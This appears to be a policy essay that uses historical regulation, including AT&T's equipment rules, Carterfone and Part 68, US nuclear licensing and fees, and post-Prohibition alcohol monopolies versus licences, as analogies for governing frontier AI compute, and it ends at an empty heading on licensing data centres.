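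Writers disagree about how far unlicensed use of the spectrum can go. Some followers of Coase oppose unlicensed bands because nobody owns them, but ITIF's *Coase and WiFi* (2015), from a technology policy think tank, argues that his reasoning supports having both licensed and unlicensed bands. Coase objected to officials controlling who used which frequency, and unlicensed bands largely remove that control. An opposing essay, Benton's *Ronald Coase and the radio spectrum*, accepts that Wi-Fi and cordless phones work over short distances, where they connect to a private cable or telephone line, but argues that wide-area mobile networks, which customers value more, need exclusive frequencies.

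Citizens-band radio, a service for short personal messages that many lorry drivers used, fits this second view. Heritage Foundation's *Communications Airwaves* cites it as the most extreme example of easy entry leading to poor service, with interference on every channel. A citizens-band set reaches for miles, so in a busy area each user can disturb many others, whereas a Wi-Fi router mostly disturbs the neighbours.

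### The Bell monopoly and foreign attachments

AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone service through its Bell System, banned customers from connecting any device that the telephone company hadn't supplied. The ban on these "foreign attachments" was in its tariff, the published terms on which a regulated company offers a service. The company could remove a foreign attachment or cut off the customer's line. In Arizona, a telephone company had a duty to supply all the necessary equipment and a monopoly on doing so, at rates that the state regulated (Arizona Court of Appeals, 1982).

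AT&T defended the ban by arguing that a badly made device could put a dangerous voltage on the line or disturb other people's calls. It also said it needed complete control over every part of the system because it was responsible for making the whole system work. If outsiders supplied some of the equipment, it argued, each side could blame the other for faults, and outside manufacturers would resist network improvements that made their products obsolete.

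Some of this was reasonable, since the network was a single electrical system and AT&T's engineers knew it better than anyone. But the ban covered everything, which looked absurd in the case of the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear a call. Although the cup had no electrical connection to anything, the FCC sided with AT&T.

In 1956 the federal appeals court in Washington overruled the FCC. It held that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The FCC then ordered AT&T to stop banning devices that did not harm its employees, its equipment or other users. AT&T rewrote its tariff to allow such devices but still forbade anything that connected its network to another communications system. The FCC let the new tariff stand for eleven years.

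### Carterfone

Thomas Carter, a Texan inventor, began selling the Carterfone in 1959. It linked a telephone to a two-way radio, so that someone on an oil rig or at another remote site could talk to a person on an ordinary telephone. An operator at the radio base station put the telephone handset in a cradle, and the Carterfone passed the sound between the two systems without a wire joining them. AT&T didn't sell anything similar, but it threatened to suspend service on lines that used the Carterfone, according to *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*, from the online History of Computer Communications.

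Carter sold about 3,500 Carterfones by 1966. He also sued AT&T under competition law, and the court left it to the FCC to decide whether the tariff was lawful. By then the FCC's officials had lost patience with general warnings of harm to the network. The economic historian Temin writes that Bernard Strassburg, the official in charge, made AT&T explain exactly how a Carterfone would damage the network.

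The hearing examiner found that the Carterfone had no material adverse effect on the telephone system, but he still thought a general ban on connecting other companies' devices might be wise. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC went further and struck down AT&T's ban. The commissioners thought it would be unfair to allow only the Carterfone and make every other manufacturer fight its own case.

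In response to AT&T's arguments, the ruling said the company could still keep out devices that caused harm and set reasonable technical standards. One company did not have to make every part of the telephone system, just as one supplier did not have to make every part of a space probe. If AT&T improved the network and changed its standards, owners of incompatible devices would have to modify them or stop using them, a risk they took when they bought their own equipment.

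The decision left AT&T free to propose the new safeguards. Its new tariffs took effect on 1 January 1969 and required a "protective connecting arrangement", a unit that sat between a customer's own equipment and the telephone line. The telephone company supplied the unit and charged for it. Equipment from AT&T didn't need one, so only customers who bought a rival's product had to pay this charge. According to a 1969 FCC order, ordinary dial telephones still had to come from the telephone company, because dialling sends signals that control the network.

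### Part 68

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences whether these precautions were necessary, and a panel of the Academy reported in 1970. It found that uncontrolled connection could do harm in four main ways. A device could put dangerous voltages on the line, send signals that were too strong, upset the line's electrical balance, or send false control signals. The panel thought that protective units could prevent this harm, and that a programme of standards and certification could prevent it without a unit from AT&T.

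Defining "harm to the network" as a short list of things an engineer could measure greatly helped the other manufacturers, because AT&T had been able to apply the phrase even to a plastic cup. Federal and state regulators spent several years discussing registration as an alternative to the protective units. The FCC adopted it in 1975 as Part 68 of its rules and later extended it to ordinary telephones, though court challenges delayed the full programme until 1977.

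It worked as follows:

1. The FCC published the technical limits that a device had to meet where it joined the telephone line. They covered voltage, signal strength, electrical balance and interference with billing.
2. The manufacturer tested the design against those limits, including after drops and electrical surges that might damage its protective circuits.
3. The manufacturer sent the results to the FCC, which registered the design. Every unit of that design carried the registration number.
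4. The customer bought the device and plugged it into a standard socket. The telephone company could ask for the number, and it could disconnect a device that was causing harm, but its approval was not required.

Unlike the English register of presses, Part 68 covered designs, and the FCC had little reason to care who owned the telephones. It was more demanding than a simple register, because a manufacturer had to pass a test before it could sell a design for connection to the telephone network. But one successful test covered any number of copies, and the FCC couldn't turn a company away on the grounds that the market already had enough telephones.

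### What happened afterwards

State regulators had expected damage from customers' own equipment. In April 1973 their national association and seventeen state commissions published a study of 1,523 problems with this equipment and concluded that the equipment had clearly made telephone service worse. Five weeks later the FCC reviewed the data and found no "statistically meaningful differences" between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own, according to History of Computer Communications. The count of 1,523 problems means little without the fault rate for AT&T's equipment, which also broke down. The data came from AT&T, which wanted the *Carterfone* decision reversed and so had an incentive to report problems.

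However, the study came before Part 68, when customers' equipment was supposed to connect through protective units, so it couldn't show what would happen without them. The better evidence is that Americans later plugged in millions of registered devices without widespread damage to the network. In 2000 the FCC decided to hand most of the standard-setting and register-keeping to private bodies, which it is unlikely to have done if customers' equipment had been bringing down the telephone system.

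The *Carterfone* decision encouraged dozens of start-ups, including Vadic and UDS, to compete with AT&T in modems, the devices that let computers exchange data over telephone lines. According to *History of Computer Communications*, they then spent years fighting for unobstructed access to the market. Registration let them sell modems that plugged straight into the wall, and makers of answering machines, fax machines and cordless phones could do the same.

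The effect on prices is harder to measure. Part 68 should have saved customers money, because they could now buy a telephone instead of renting one for as long as they had a line, and buyers of rival equipment no longer had to pay for a protective unit. But electronics were getting cheaper anyway, and the government broke up the Bell System in 1984, so Part 68 does not account for the whole fall in telephone prices.

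### When testing the device is enough

Part 68 worked because an engineer could test a telephone on a bench for dangers such as putting too much voltage on the line. The results held no matter who bought the phone, and it made almost no difference how many other people owned the same model.

The interference of 1926 came from the combination of stations. Testing each transmitter on a bench could not have prevented it, because even a perfectly built one would ruin a neighbour's broadcast if it used the same frequency at the same time. Preventing the interference meant deciding who could transmit where and when. Registration under the 1912 Act let the government identify the stations but, after *Zenith*, gave it no power to make that decision.

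Some cases fall in between. Several telephones on one line could draw too much current for any of them to ring properly, even though each had passed its test. Part 68 required manufacturers to print on the label how much ringing power a phone used, so that customers could add up the figures. The problem also affected only the household that caused it. Power limits similarly keep most Wi-Fi interference near its source, whereas citizens-band sets could follow the rules and still make a channel useless for miles around. Frontier compute is closer to citizens-band radio, because a chip that passes every technical test can still be used to train a dangerous model, depending on who uses it and for what.

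Even when a test can prevent the harm, who controls the test matters. AT&T's protective units and the FCC's registration programme guarded against much the same electrical faults. But with the protective units, a manufacturer's customers had to pay AT&T, its largest competitor, before they could use its product. The FCC's programme instead required the manufacturer to meet a published standard.

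## Atomic energy in the United States: from state monopoly to licences and fees

In 1946 the US government took ownership of nearly all plants that could make fissile material for atomic bombs, and of all the material itself. In 1954 Congress let private companies own power reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues the licences and recovers most of its budget through fees from the companies that hold them. Some people would like to copy the NRC for AI.

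### Ownership and secrecy in 1946

An atomic bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* called both "fissionable material" and gave all of it to a new five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with compensation for anyone who already had some. Only the AEC could own the plants that made it, except for research equipment too small to make enough for a weapon within a reasonable time.

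Private firms could still run the AEC's plants as contractors, if they accepted frequent inspections. Researchers and hospitals could borrow fissionable material in amounts too small for a bomb, and the AEC had to take it back from anyone who broke the safety rules.

The Act also allowed licences for civilian uses. The AEC had to make them non-exclusive, could revoke them at any time, and had to refuse or restrict any that might help create a monopoly. But no licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material, even as a by-product, and a uranium-fuelled reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so in effect a company couldn't own a power reactor.

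Information about atomic energy was secret by default. "Restricted data" meant everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the AEC decided that publication would be safe. Anyone who disclosed such data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. According to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, the Act was the first American statute to set up a programme to restrict information.

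### The Baruch Plan

The Act allowed for an international monopoly, because any part of it that conflicted with a later international agreement would lapse. In June 1946, while Congress was still working on the bill, the financier Bernard Baruch proposed such an agreement to the United Nations on behalf of the United States. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities.

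The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 argued that inspection alone would fail. A country could run a plant for peaceful purposes and later switch it to making bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at its intentions. If an international authority alone could own such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

The plan failed mainly because neither side would go first. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union, which had no bombs, wanted them banned and existing ones destroyed first. Baruch also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The Soviet Union refused to give up the veto or let an outside body own part of its industry. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained,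 and the plan could not work without them. Milder terms might not have helped, since Stalin already had a bomb programme, which carried out its first test in 1949.

### Private reactors and private fuel

The Cold War rivalry that had closed the industry to private owners in 1946 also helped to open it in 1954. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, reports that the country had no immediate need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian reactors first and win over countries short of energy. Companies had also told Congress in 1953 that they could not make progress without access to the secret data.

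The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave private companies access to atomic energy data and let them own reactors under licence. The government kept title to the fuel and lent it to them, and in 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission offered to waive the charge for using it for seven years. In 1964 Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel. That law expressly left the government's powers of control unchanged, according to notes to the United States Code reproduced by CustomsMobile.

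| | 1946 | 1954 | 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Government only | Private companies, under licence | Private companies, under licence |
| Fissionable material | Government property, on loan for research and medicine | Government property, also on loan to reactor owners | Private ownership allowed, under licence |
| Data on civilian power | Secret unless the AEC released it | Open to industry on easier terms | As in 1954 |
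| Atomic weapons | Government only | Government only | Government only |

Owning civilian nuclear fuel seems to have given the government little extra control over it, because licences already determined who could hold the fuel and under what conditions.

Few companies rushed to build nuclear plants after 1954. By August 1955 five utilities or groups of utilities had announced plans, which was more than the AEC had expected. The others held back because they could see that nuclear power would cost much more than coal or oil for years, and they worried about accidents. In 1956 impatient Democrats in Congress proposed that the AEC build six pilot plants itself, but the bill narrowly failed.

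### How a reactor gets its licence

A company can apply to build and operate a power reactor in two steps or one. Under the two-step procedure, which dates from 1954, the company first obtains a construction permit and then, once it has built the plant, an operating licence. The AEC granted early permits for unfinished designs if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not put the public at undue risk. This allowed engineers to settle open questions during construction, but a utility could spend heavily on a plant and then have to alter it. A later procedure combines both permissions in a single licence. In March 2026 the NRC approved a further set of rules, Part 53, for designs that differ from today's water-cooled reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

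The applicant describes the site, the design and how it will run the plant, and analyses what could go wrong. NRC staff review the application. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts from outside the staff, also reviews applications for new reactors. By law the NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and it may require more if the benefits exceed the costs. The law doesn't define "adequate" with a number, and in 1956 the advisory committee's chairman told Congress that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment".

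Members of the public can challenge an application at a hearing, and the law requires hearings on some applications even if nobody opposes them. According to Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, only the commissioners can issue a reactor licence. The NRC can approve a reactor design in advance, much as the FCC registered telephone designs, but each plant still needs its own licence because the danger also depends on the site and the operator.

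The first operating licence lasts 40 years, and the NRC can extend it by 20. Inspectors work at the plants full time. The NRC can revoke a licence if the owner lied in the application or broke the licence's conditions. More often it orders a plant to stay shut until the owner has fixed the problem, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after operators fell asleep on duty.

### The promoter as regulator

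The 1954 Act required the AEC to make weapons, promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby worried that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns, on the shore of Lake Erie. The AEC granted the construction permit despite its safeguards committee's reservations, and its overseers in Congress were furious. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped.

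Congress had told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to create the nuclear power industry, so companies had little need to capture the agency. Walker and Wellock conclude that the priority the AEC gave to weapons and to promoting nuclear power gradually damaged public confidence in its safety work. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, gave its licensing powers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved its promotional work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

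### The liability cap

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited how much a reactor's owner would have to pay the public after an accident. Without a limit, one accident could have bankrupted a utility. The cap has risen since, and Congress has extended the scheme to 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains how it works today:

1. The owner buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million a year.
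2. If damage exceeds $500 million, every reactor in the scheme contributes up to about $158 million, whoever caused the accident. With 95 reactors, that makes about $15 billion.
3. If that may not be enough, a surcharge of up to 5 per cent brings the total to a little over $16 billion. Congress then decides whether to provide more.

The second layer gives every owner a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. But the cap is a subsidy, because owners don't pay for insurance against damage above it. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan forced an estimated 160,000 people from their homes. Split among that many people, $16 billion would come to $100,000 each for homes, land, lost businesses and illness.

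### Fees from licensees

By law the NRC must recover its budget from applicants and licence holders, except for certain taxpayer-funded activities. The agency's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives the amounts for that year.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| NRC budget | $971.5 million |
| Recovered through fees | $818.8 million (84 per cent) |
| of which annual fees | $630.6 million |
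| of which charges for reviews, inspections and other services | $188.2 million |
| Annual fee for each power reactor | $5.554 million, plus $325,000 for spent fuel and decommissioning |
| Standard rate for an hour of staff time | $337 |
| Reduced rate for advanced reactor applicants | $154 |

A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the annual fee adds about 0.07 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. A 77-megawatt reactor paying the same fee would pay nearly 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. The NRC avoids this by charging small reactors on a sliding scale. For a large plant, the annual fee is too small to explain why nuclear power is expensive.

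The fee also depends on how many reactors share the cost, so when one closes, the others have to pay more. In 2026 the return of Palisades, a closed plant in Michigan preparing to restart, brought the number of reactors paying the fee to 95 and limited the fee increase.

### Safety, costs and the number of firms

The worst accident at an American commercial reactor was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. As of 2018, no accident had caused public damage that exceeded the first layer of insurance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018).

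That is a good record, but it can't show how much licensing contributed, because severe accidents should be rare even under mediocre regulation. Suppose each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident every year. Ninety-four reactors would have an 83 per cent chance of operating for twenty years without one. If the risk doubled, they would still have a 69 per cent chance, so a regulator could let safety decline badly and see nothing unusual for decades.

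Critics say the NRC avoids safety rules that would be expensive for the industry, while the industry says existing safety margins are large. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered all plants to prepare for worse floods and earthquakes than their designers had assumed. But in 2015 it decided not to pursue a rule requiring filters on the vents that release pressure in an accident. In 2019 it dropped a draft requirement that emergency equipment withstand newly estimated flood and earthquake risks, because most commissioners thought the costs outweighed the benefits.

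New plants have been few and expensive. Companies had announced up to 30 reactors by late 2008, but most of those plans stalled after gas prices fell. Two reactors in Georgia entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, while the owners of two identical reactors in South Carolina abandoned construction in July 2017. Both projects ran far over budget and behind schedule. Watts Bar 2, a reactor in Tennessee, got its operating licence in 2015 after its owner had paused construction for two decades.

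The United States has 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites. Some companies run several sites, so there must be fewer than 54 operators. The law sets no limit on their number, and the high cost of a plant probably keeps out more companies than the NRC refuses. The Congressional Research Service's list of planned demonstration reactors includes several by young companies such as Kairos and Oklo. It also includes a small research reactor at Abilene Christian University in Texas, which already has its construction permit.

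### How much of the cost is due to regulation?

Thirteen American reactors shut for good between 2013 and April 2022. The Congressional Research Service attributes seven of the closures to competition in electricity markets, three to expensive repairs and three to agreements with state regulators. Safety rules add to running costs, so they may have contributed, but cheap gas would have hurt these plants under any regulator. Joe Dominguez, the head of Constellation, the largest American operator, said in May 2025 that regulatory delay was the industry's biggest problem and complained of "answering silly questions", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. However, the Three Mile Island reactor that his company is now trying to restart closed for economic reasons.

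The Georgia and South Carolina projects are a better test for new plants. Both had combined licences, which spare the owner a second full review after construction, yet their costs still rose out of control during construction. The design was new, the suppliers were out of practice, and the designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. But a combined licence also ties the builder to a detailed design, and some changes during construction need the NRC's approval.

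Either side could cite the case of NuScale, which designs small reactors. The utilities behind its first plant, in Idaho, cancelled the project in November 2023 after delays and cost overruns. The NRC approved NuScale's 77-megawatt design eighteen months later.

Most of the cost of regulation probably comes from thicker walls, backup systems, paperwork and extra checks on parts. These costs are harder to measure than fees and review times because they appear in the builder's accounts as materials or labour. A careful owner would have paid for some of them anyway, so any estimate of regulation's share of the cost depends on how much.

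### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 Congress and President Trump have acted on the view that regulation is a large part of the problem. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 told the NRC to make its reviews more efficient and reduced fees for advanced reactor applicants. Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 told the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on renewals within 12, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). Fee caps enforce the deadlines. Once a review reaches its cap, the NRC can't bill the applicant for more hours, which gives it a reason to finish promptly but also to stop asking questions.

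New rules followed in 2026:

- In July the NRC proposed to stop requiring plants to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and to rely on specific limits instead.
- In October it let applicants reuse test data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and Defense had tried out.
- In November it set time limits of 18, 12 or 6 months for contested hearings, depending on their complexity. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that hearings can now start before the staff finish their technical review.
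- Also in November, it moved to limit the safeguards committee to the reviews that the law requires and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

The NRC says the rules on test data and hearings leave its safety standards unchanged. That seems right, because those rules affect evidence and timing. The radiation proposal, however, would change a standard. The NRC says exposure would stay within safe limits, while the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, says workers and the public could receive higher doses so that the industry can save money.

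The agency also expected to have about 121 fewer full-time staff on direct safety and licensing work in fiscal year 2026 than the year before. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

Some members of Congress fear that the old conflict of interest is returning. In June 2025 the White House dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended, and it now requires the NRC to submit its rules for approval. Stein, who supports reform, replies that the NRC has never been wholly independent of the rest of government, and that it needs independence from the industry. This doesn't fully address the concern, because the AEC's bias came from its own duty to promote nuclear power. The May 2025 orders also allow the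 Departments of Energy and Defense to authorise some reactors on federal land without the NRC, so agencies that want reactors built will again judge the safety of those reactors.

If the NRC meets its deadlines and new plants still cost too much, slow licensing was probably not the main obstacle. It will take years to find out, because companies first have to build several plants under the new rules.

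Compute has no equivalent of the minimum amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. But a provider can cut off a customer's access to chips immediately, while a government that has lent out plutonium has to physically recover it.

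## Alcohol sales after Prohibition: state monopoly against private licences and taxes

National Prohibition ended in December 1933, and each American state then had to decide who could sell alcohol. Some opened state-owned shops for spirits, but most licensed private shops and taxed what they sold. Several states that started with a monopoly later allowed private shops, so researchers can compare sales before and after the change.

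### How the states divided

Towns and counties had done most of the alcohol regulation before Prohibition, and few state legislators knew much about it. Many legislators relied on *Toward Liquor Control* (1933), a study that John D. Rockefeller Jr. had commissioned from Raymond Fosdick, his adviser, and Albert Scott, the head of an engineering firm. It recommended that each state sell strong drink through its own shops, and described a licensing system under a single state board for states that wouldn't do this.

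A model law followed in January 1934, with a version for each system. *From Prohibition to Regulation* (Levine and Reinarman, 1991) reports that one of the law's drafters later estimated that 15 states had copied the monopoly version almost word for word. *The Creation of State-Level Regulatory Systems* (Carp, 2012), an undergraduate thesis, examined 40 states that had legalised sales by 1935 and found that about two-thirds chose licences. The estimate of 15 may therefore be slightly too high, or it may include states that legalised alcohol later.

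The state monopolies covered only bottles to take away, usually of spirits and sometimes of wine, while bars and restaurants stayed in private hands. According to *Regulating Availability*, a research review, no state set up a complete monopoly, and the monopoly states also tended to have stricter rules for their private sellers.

### The case against private profit

Fosdick and Scott worried more about private profit than about the number of shops. A licensed seller earns his living from sales, so he will always want to sell more and will fight any rule that stops him. Limiting the number of licences doesn't change that. A clerk on a state salary gains nothing from an extra sale, and the state can close a shop or raise a price without an owner going to court. They thought that once private profit was gone, it would be easy to decide how many shops to have and where.

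Fosdick and Scott proposed a three-member board, with overlapping nine-year terms, to run the shops and set prices. The shops would sell spirits, fortified wine and any beer above 3.2 per cent alcohol. Private firms would still make the drinks, because Fosdick and Scott blamed nearly all the harm on retail sales.

South Carolina's state liquor system, which ran from 1892 to 1906 and failed, was an awkward precedent for state monopoly. Fosdick and Scott replied that South Carolina had monopolised only the wholesale trade. It paid its retail agents according to how much they sold, and gave the jobs to political supporters. This fits their argument about incentives, but it also shows that state ownership alone doesn't remove the profit motive. A state treasury can also come to depend on liquor money. Fosdick and Scott wanted the board to set prices without regard to revenue, which is hard for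 a state that is short of cash.

They conceded that no American state had tried their plan and that foreign experience was far from conclusive. Licensing worked better than they had expected. Levine and Reinarman report that most sellers obeyed the rules on opening hours, food and seating, because a liquor licence was profitable and the state could revoke it. Alcohol consumption per person of drinking age didn't return to its 1915 level until about 1970. The Depression and the Second World War explain part of the delay, and the national figure combines monopoly and licence states, but licensing in most of the country clearly hadn't led to a surge in drinking.

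It did less to promote competition among producers. By the end of the 1930s, four companies made about four-fifths of the country's spirits. Regulators preferred to deal with a few large firms, which were easier to police. The industry fiercely opposed new public-health rules, as Fosdick and Scott had predicted.

### What happened when monopolies ended

The main evidence comes from *Effects of Alcohol Retail Privatization on Excessive Alcohol Consumption and Related Harms* (Hahn, Middleton and colleagues, 2012), a review for the Community Preventive Services Task Force, an independent American panel on public health. It found 17 studies of 12 privatisations that took place between 1950 and 2000 in seven American states, two Canadian provinces and Finland.

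Where a study had a comparison area, the reviewers calculated the effect like this:

effect = (sales after ÷ sales before, where the shops went private) ÷ (sales after ÷ sales before, in the comparison area) − 1

If sales doubled in a state that privatised but rose by 25 per cent in a neighbouring state that did not, the effect would be 2 ÷ 1.25 − 1, or 60 per cent. Across the studies, the median effect was a 44.4 per cent increase in sales of the privatised drink. The middle half of the results ranged from 4.5 to 122.5 per cent, so the median is a poor forecast for any particular state. Sales of other drinks fell by a median of only 2.2 per cent.

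A 44.4 per cent rise in wine sales can produce a much smaller rise in total drinking. According to Levine and Reinarman's figures, the average American of drinking age consumed 2.7 gallons of pure alcohol in 1975, of which wine supplied about 0.3. A 44.4 per cent rise in wine sales would have added 0.13 gallons, and a 2.2 per cent fall in sales of other alcohol would have removed 0.05, so total consumption would have risen by about 3 per cent.

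Researchers disagree about how much sales rose after Iowa privatised wine in 1985 and spirits in 1987. Wagenaar and Holder found that wine sales rose by 93 per cent. Mulford and Fitzgerald found a lasting increase of 0.5 per cent, after an initial jump that faded within about three years. For spirits, the estimates were 9.5 and 0.7 per cent respectively. The two teams studied different periods with different statistical models, and Wagenaar and Holder counted wine coolers, a mixed drink, as wine.

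Most studies found that prices went up after privatisation. Sales still rose, because private shops had more branches, longer hours, a wider choice and more advertising. In Iowa, only 37 per cent of recent spirits buyers had noticed the higher prices.

### Washington in 2012

In March 2011 the Community Preventive Services Task Force (2011) recommended against further privatisation. That November, after heavy lobbying by the retailer Costco, Washington State voted to end its monopoly. The state shops closed by June 2012, and private sellers began paying the state new fees on their spirits sales.

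County Health Rankings' *Retail alcohol sale privatization* cites a study that found more outlets and more assaults after privatization, although a change in one state's assault rate can have many causes. Another study, listed by NABCA, the association of states with alcohol monopolies, estimated that Washington residents began buying more alcohol across the state border. If so, Washington's sales figures would understate how much its residents drank. A state that relies on high fees or taxes has the same difficulty, because buyers near a border can avoid them.

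### Modelling the end of Sweden's monopoly

Systembolaget, Sweden's state chain, is the only seller of take-away drinks above 3.5 per cent alcohol. It has 436 shops, closes them on Sundays and has a legal duty to reduce harm. Stockwell, Sherk and colleagues (2018) modelled two replacements for it in *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly*. In one, private liquor stores would take over, with three times as many outlets. In the other, all 6,900 Swedish grocery stores would sell alcohol.

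| What would change | Effect with private liquor stores | Effect with grocery stores |
|---|---|---|
| More outlets | +9.5% | +16.4% |
| Sunday opening | +1.0% | +1.2% |
| Longer hours on other days | +3.8% | +4.8% |
| Higher average prices | −2.8% | −1.4% |
| Lower prices for the cheapest drinks | +13.3% | +16.7% |
| More promotion | +2.5% | +5.0% |
| Sum of these effects on recorded sales | +27.3% | +42.7% |
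| All drinking, including unrecorded | +20.0% | +31.2% |

Total drinking would rise by less than recorded sales because Swedes would buy less unrecorded alcohol, for example on trips abroad. The model predicts 763 more deaths a year if liquor stores sell the alcohol and 1,234 more if grocery stores do.

Stockwell and colleagues took these effects from separate studies and added them up. Nobody has observed them together in Sweden, and some research suggests that the combined effect of several changes is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The largest effect in the table, from lower prices for the cheapest drinks, is based on how buyers responded to minimum prices in one Canadian province, Saskatchewan.

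Most of the increase comes from things that a licensing authority could in principle control, by capping the number of shops, keeping them shut on Sundays and setting a minimum price. Stockwell and colleagues accept this but doubt that such controls would last, because private sellers lobby and sue. The Scottish Parliament voted for a minimum price in 2012, but legal action led by the industry delayed it for six years. Fosdick and Scott made the same argument with weaker evidence. The number of shops directly affects how much people drink, and private profit makes it harder for a government to keep that number down.

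### The price rise that would match a monopoly

A tax reduces drinking by raising the price. The Community Preventive Services Task Force recommends higher alcohol taxes as well as public shops, and expects the benefit to be proportional to the tax increase (*Alcohol Excessive Consumption*). Economists measure buyers' response as a price elasticity, the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. The Swedish elasticities in Stockwell and colleagues' model are −0.79 for beer, −0.57 for wine and −0.96 for spirits.

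Suppose Sweden switched to private liquor stores and wanted to use price alone to bring beer sales back down. If beer sales had risen by the same 27.3 per cent as recorded sales as a whole:

1. Sales are now 1.273 times their old level.
2. If the price is multiplied by P, sales are multiplied by P^(−0.79).
3. To return to the old level, 1.273 × P^(−0.79) must equal 1.
4. So P = 1.273^(1 ÷ 0.79) = 1.36, a price rise of 36 per cent.

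| | Price rise needed with private liquor stores | Price rise needed with grocery stores |
|---|---|---|
| Beer | 36% | 57% |
| Wine | 53% | 87% |
| Spirits | 29% | 45% |

The tax would have to rise by a larger percentage than the price. If tax made up half the price of a bottle of beer and shops passed on the whole increase, the tax would have to rise by 72 per cent to raise the price by 36 per cent.

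Even these figures are probably too low. The elasticity for beer partly reflects people switching to wine or spirits when beer prices rise, and they couldn't avoid the increase that way if all alcohol prices rose. Large price rises would also send more Swedes abroad to buy alcohol. On the other hand, a fixed tax per gram of alcohol would fall hardest on the cheapest drinks, as the English stamp duty did on the cheapest newspapers. Since cheap drink is the largest single item in the liquor-store model, this tax might work better than the average elasticities suggest.

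Taxes and access controls also affect different people. A tax raises prices for moderate drinkers as well as heavy ones, and it does not stop a shop from selling to a 15-year-old. State shops tend to be stricter than private ones about checking ages and refusing drunk customers. Stockwell and colleagues left this difference out of their model because they had no good way to measure its effect.

### From sales to harm

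The states that chose monopolies already differed from those that chose licences. Carp found that some had many residents of Canadian descent, who may have been familiar with Canada's state liquor shops. Others, such as Virginia and Idaho, were rural and religiously conservative and made many bootlegging arrests. People there might have drunk less under any system, so a simple comparison of monopoly and licence states is weak evidence. Before-and-after studies avoid this problem if the difference between states is constant, but they can still mislead if a state privatises when demand is already rising.

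Nearly all the studies in the review measured sales. Hahn and colleagues defend this with the theory that a population that drinks twice as much on average has about four times as many heavy drinkers. By that rule, the 20 per cent increase in drinking in Stockwell and colleagues' paper would mean 44 per cent more heavy drinkers (1.2² = 1.44).

The few direct measurements of harm are less clear:

- In Iowa, night-time car crashes fell by 1.6 per cent and liver cirrhosis by 5.5 per cent after privatisation, although recorded sales had gone up. The study didn't compare Iowa with other states, where the figures may have fallen further.
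- In Alberta, gradual privatisation went with 11 per cent fewer traffic deaths, but the margin of error ran from a 34 per cent fall to a 19 per cent rise.
- In 1977 Sweden took medium-strength beer out of most shops, and outlets fell from 11,550 to 300. Hospital admissions for alcoholism, intoxication and alcoholic psychosis fell by 20 per cent among people aged 10 to 19. Crashes also fell, but assaults rose in three of the four age groups, and many of the changes were not statistically significant.

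Finland provides the best evidence on individual drinkers. Researchers interviewed the same people before and after grocery stores began selling medium-strength beer in 1969. On average they drank 1.7 litres more pure alcohol a year, and even people who had reported no recent drinking at the first interview drank more. But people's own reports of their drinking are unreliable, and the study did not measure illness or violence.

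Average consumption is a reasonable guide to alcohol's total harm because millions of drinkers each contribute to that harm. The greatest fear about frontier compute is that a single customer will do enormous damage, and a tax or a monopoly could sharply cut average use without stopping that customer.

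## Proposals to license data centres and large training runs

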